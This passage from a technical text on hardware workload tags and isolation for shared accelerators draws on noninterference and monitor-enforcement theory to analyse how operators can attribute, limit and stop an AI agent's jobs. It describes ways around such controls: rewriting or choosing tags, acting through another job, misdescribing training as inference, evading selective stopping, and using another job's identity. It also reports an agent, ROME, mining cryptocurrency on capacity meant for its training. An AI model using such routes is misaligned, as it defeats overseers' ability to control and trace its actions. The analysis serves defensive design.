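Lampson lists ways for data to escape, but a list may be incomplete. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) instead defines separation by its result. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees.

In their model, a machine receives a sequence of commands, w, and each command carries the name of the user who gave it. Let view(u, w) be the output that user u sees after the machine has carried out w. Let P_G(w) be the same sequence without any commands from group G. Then G does not interfere with group H if

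view(u, w) = view(u, P_G(w)), for every sequence w and every user u in H

Suppose the inference service writes 7 to its memory, the simulation launches a function, and the service then reads its memory. Deleting the simulation's command leaves only the write and the read. If the service reads 7 both with and without that command, this sequence passes the test. Proving noninterference requires showing that every possible sequence passes.

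The result also depends on what counts as output. If the service sees only the value 7, correct page tables can keep the simulation from interfering. If it also sees how long the read took, accelerator 5 fails the test, because the simulation's memory traffic can delay the read. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output function includes everything the system shows a user, and don't try to describe what users learn in other ways. A proof that leaves out timing therefore doesn't rule out timing attacks.

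The same approach can define an unalterable tag. In one of Goguen and Meseguer's examples, only a security officer may change the table of permissions, so anyone else's attempts to change it must have no effect. On the example server, the commands would be those that change tags, and the kernel driver would take the officer's place. If A is the set of those commands and T is every user except the driver, the condition is

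view(u, w) = view(u, P_T,A(w)), for every sequence w and every user u

Here P_T,A deletes only the commands in A that came from users in T. A tenant may try to relabel its work, but everyone must see the same results as if it hadn't tried.

*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) connects this definition to reference monitors. In Rushby's version, a function, dom, assigns each action to a security domain, much as a tag assigns a command to a job. Rushby proves that access checks can guarantee noninterference if they work as intended and the permissions match the policy. For example, if the simulation can change a memory location that the service can read, the policy must allow information to flow from the simulation to the service.

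The proof takes dom as given. If the file-conversion service copies the training customer's model at the agent's request, dom assigns the copying to the service. Every check can then work as intended even though the agent had no right to the model.

Some systems must let one party influence another, but only through an intermediary. Rushby's example is a device that encrypts messages before they reach a network. The encrypted message still depends on the original, so full noninterference is too strict. Rushby's definition permits the influence if a suitable action by the intermediary comes between the two parties. A model owner who lets secret weights affect public answers only through a trusted gate needs a rule of this kind.

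### What a monitor can enforce by watching

A designer may want to know whether hardware could enforce a rule while a program runs. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considers monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. They can't see what the program will do later or what it would have done with other inputs. Schneider shows that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if three things are true:

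1. Each run either follows or breaks the rule by itself, regardless of other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing it does later can put that right.
3. Any run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, although "safety" has a narrower meaning here than in AI safety. One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs to remember only whether the program has read a file. But the designer has to identify every way of sending a message, or the program could use one that the monitor doesn't recognise.

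A ban on information leaks is not a safety property. Suppose one of the simulation's memory reads takes 105 nanoseconds when the inference service is busy and 100 when it is idle. A 105-nanosecond read looks harmless in a single run, and the leak appears only when someone compares the two runs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) extends the theory to rules like this, which apply to sets of runs.

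A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, such as never letting two tenants use the same accelerator. That rule also forbids many runs that would have leaked nothing, so dedicated hardware can waste a lot of capacity.

A monitor cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider considers a rule that no user may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. The monitor can't enforce this rule by stopping the program, because time continues to pass. It could enforce a limit on the number of steps instead, because stopping the program also stops the count.

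Schneider's monitor must also be able to stop the program, and the program must not be able to change the monitor's records. A workload tag is often one of those records, since it identifies the workload whose steps the monitor is watching.

### Four ways around a tag

These theories suggest four questions to ask about any property that depends on a tag:

- What fails if the workload can rewrite its tag?
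- What fails if it can choose among several tags?
- What fails if it can get another job to act for it?
- What fails if it keeps its true tag but misdescribes its work?

Making a tag unalterable directly prevents only the rewriting of that tag. Suppose the training customer has two accounts, one with a strict limit on training and one without. The host can tag every job correctly, but the customer still chooses which account to use, and therefore which limit applies. The operator could prevent the customer from avoiding the strict limit by applying one limit to both accounts. Linux's core-scheduling cookies have a similar weakness, since a program can't set a cookie's value but may be able to request a new cookie.

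When one job acts for another, as the file-conversion service did for the agent, the tag identifies only the job that did the work. Misdescribing a job, such as calling a training run "inference", doesn't involve the tag, so the operator has to examine the work itself.

An unalterable tag can still help with these problems indirectly by giving the operator a reliable identifier to attach other evidence to. If a classifier detects training on accelerator 6, for example, the operator can use the tag to find out which job to ask about.

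### Seven properties compared

The table applies these questions to seven things people might want from a tag. "Operator" appears where the person relying on the tag has reason to distrust the operator as well as the workload.

| Property | Are self-declared labels enough? | Whom must the tag be protected from? | What else does it require? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance hints | Yes, if lying brings no gain and can't hurt others | Nobody, under those conditions | Prices or limits that remove any gain from lying |
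| Fair accounting | No | Tenants, and the operator if customers doubt their bills | Accurate counters, and a way to charge the real caller |
| Memory isolation | No | Workloads, and the operator in confidential computing | A check on every path, denial by default, and clearing of reused memory |
| Freedom from leaks | No | Any workload that shares the hardware | Separation of everything that affects timing, or a limit on the leak |
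| Attribution | No | Everyone who might be responsible, including the operator | Records that link the tag to a job, an account and a person, and that identify the caller |
| Selective stopping | No | The workload and any host software it might take over | Control of all the job's queues, and a way to interrupt running work |
| Limits on training | No | The developer, and the operator if it might help the developer | A check on the work itself, and a total across chips and accounts |

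**Performance hints** need the least protection. The simulation could carry a hint that it will read each piece of data only once, so the cache needn't keep it. If the hint is false, the simulation slows itself down. Tenants have more reason to lie about urgency, because each would like its jobs to run first. The operator could allow each tenant 60 urgent minutes a day, so that using them on routine work would leave fewer for emergencies. A malicious tenant might still lie to harm another tenant, even if this also hurts its own jobs, so the operator also has to limit how much any hint can affect other jobs.

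That daily allowance would depend on **fair accounting**. If the simulation could use the inference service's tag, the service would be billed for the simulation's work. Misdescribing the work matters here only if the price depends on the kind of work, such as when the operator discounts scientific computing. The bill can also be wrong even if every tag is correct. The fault in NVIDIA's T241 processor made bandwidth readings 64 times too low, although nobody had altered a tag.

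**Memory isolation** needs assigned tags because a job that could select another job's page table could read that job's data. Isolation works even if a job's description is false. If a job described as a simulation is secretly training a model, the page tables still keep it out of an inference service's memory.

The hardware also has to check every route to the memory, as Anderson's second condition requires. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call this complete mediation and pair it with fail-safe defaults, under which a system grants access only when a rule permits it. VFIO's mode without an IOMMU lacks complete mediation. An SMMU that lets every request through when software turns it off violates fail-safe defaults. In both cases, a correct tag doesn't help because nothing checks it.

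**Freedom from leaks** requires more than tags. Memory barriers, for example, leak information between MIG instances by affecting their neighbours' timing, and noninterference would require the chip to remove that effect. A monitor that watches one run at a time can't recognise the leak. The practical choices are to stop sharing the chip, force each job into a fixed pattern of use, or accept a leak up to a certain rate.

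**Selective stopping** also needs assigned tags, so that the operator doesn't stop the wrong job. It needs complete mediation too, because if the agent had ten processes and the operator stopped only nine, the tenth could continue the work or start new processes. The operator therefore needs a group that automatically includes new processes, and a link from that group to every accelerator queue its processes use.

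An operator who finds the right queues must also be able to stop the work in them. On most of the chips tested, XSched has to wait for running commands to finish. Loki protects tags very well but doesn't ensure that the operator can stop work. Zeldovich and colleagues say that malicious kernel code could keep control of the processor or enter an endless loop. Loki's trusted monitor could prevent this by taking over timers and scheduling, but it would then contain more code and be harder to analyse completely.

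The operator may also have to stop work that the agent requested elsewhere. If the agent has sent a long prompt to the inference service, suspending accelerator 7 won't stop the service from answering. The service's own software would have to remove the request from its batch.

**Limits on training** are, at least in theory, safety properties in Schneider's sense. A monitor could count the operations in a training run and stop the run before the total exceeds 10²³. But the monitor has to distinguish training from inference, and a forward pass can look the same in both. It might have to count the pass provisionally until it detects whether a backward pass follows.

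The developer could also stay below the limit by dividing the work among several accounts. An unalterable tag would show only which job each result belonged to, so the inspector would need to connect those accounts and check the work itself.

### Could strong isolation make tags unnecessary?

A sceptic could argue that operators should restrict what each workload can do instead of labelling it. If the agent has its own accelerator, one folder and no network connection, and the system denies everything else by default, there seems to be no need for the hardware to check which workload is making a request, because no forbidden request can succeed.

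Some designs already work much like this. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. The system checks the ticket, not the holder's name. CHERI applies the idea to pointers. Core slicing does not share cores, so it needs no tags inside them.

For memory isolation, a dedicated accelerator behind a correctly configured IOMMU generally needs no label to distinguish one job from another inside the chip. The IOMMU still uses the requester ID to find the right permissions, but that ID identifies a device rather than a workload. Dedicated hardware also reduces leaks in a way that better tags can't.

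Attribution is harder to provide without tags, because isolation limits what a job can do but doesn't show which job took a permitted action. Suppose the agent and the simulation both have valid tickets to contact a website, and one of them sends it an attack. If the two tickets are identical, or one job can pass its ticket to the other, the operator can't tell from the ticket which job sent the attack. The operator could give each job a different ticket and record which one was used, but the ticket would then serve as a tag.

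Separate machines would make attribution easier, because the website's complaint might lead to a machine that only one tenant had used. The operator would still need a reliable record of who had the machine at 2:14. If the operator were a suspect, an investigator would have to protect that record from the operator too.

To stop a job, the operator also has to identify its work among everything else that is running. Permissions set in advance are not enough, because they don't cover everything the job may later do wrong. The ROME agent, for example, mined cryptocurrency on capacity that its developers had provided for its training. A stricter sandbox could have blocked its outside connection, but the developers would have had to anticipate the problem.

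If the agent has accelerator 7 to itself, the operator can switch off the chip without identifying the agent's individual commands. On accelerator 5, switching off the chip would also stop the simulation or the inference service. The operator could instead make every permission expire after a minute and stop a job by refusing to renew its permission. This fits the principle of denial by default, but the system must still identify which job is requesting a renewal. If the agent could use the simulation's identity, it would receive the renewal meant for the simulation.
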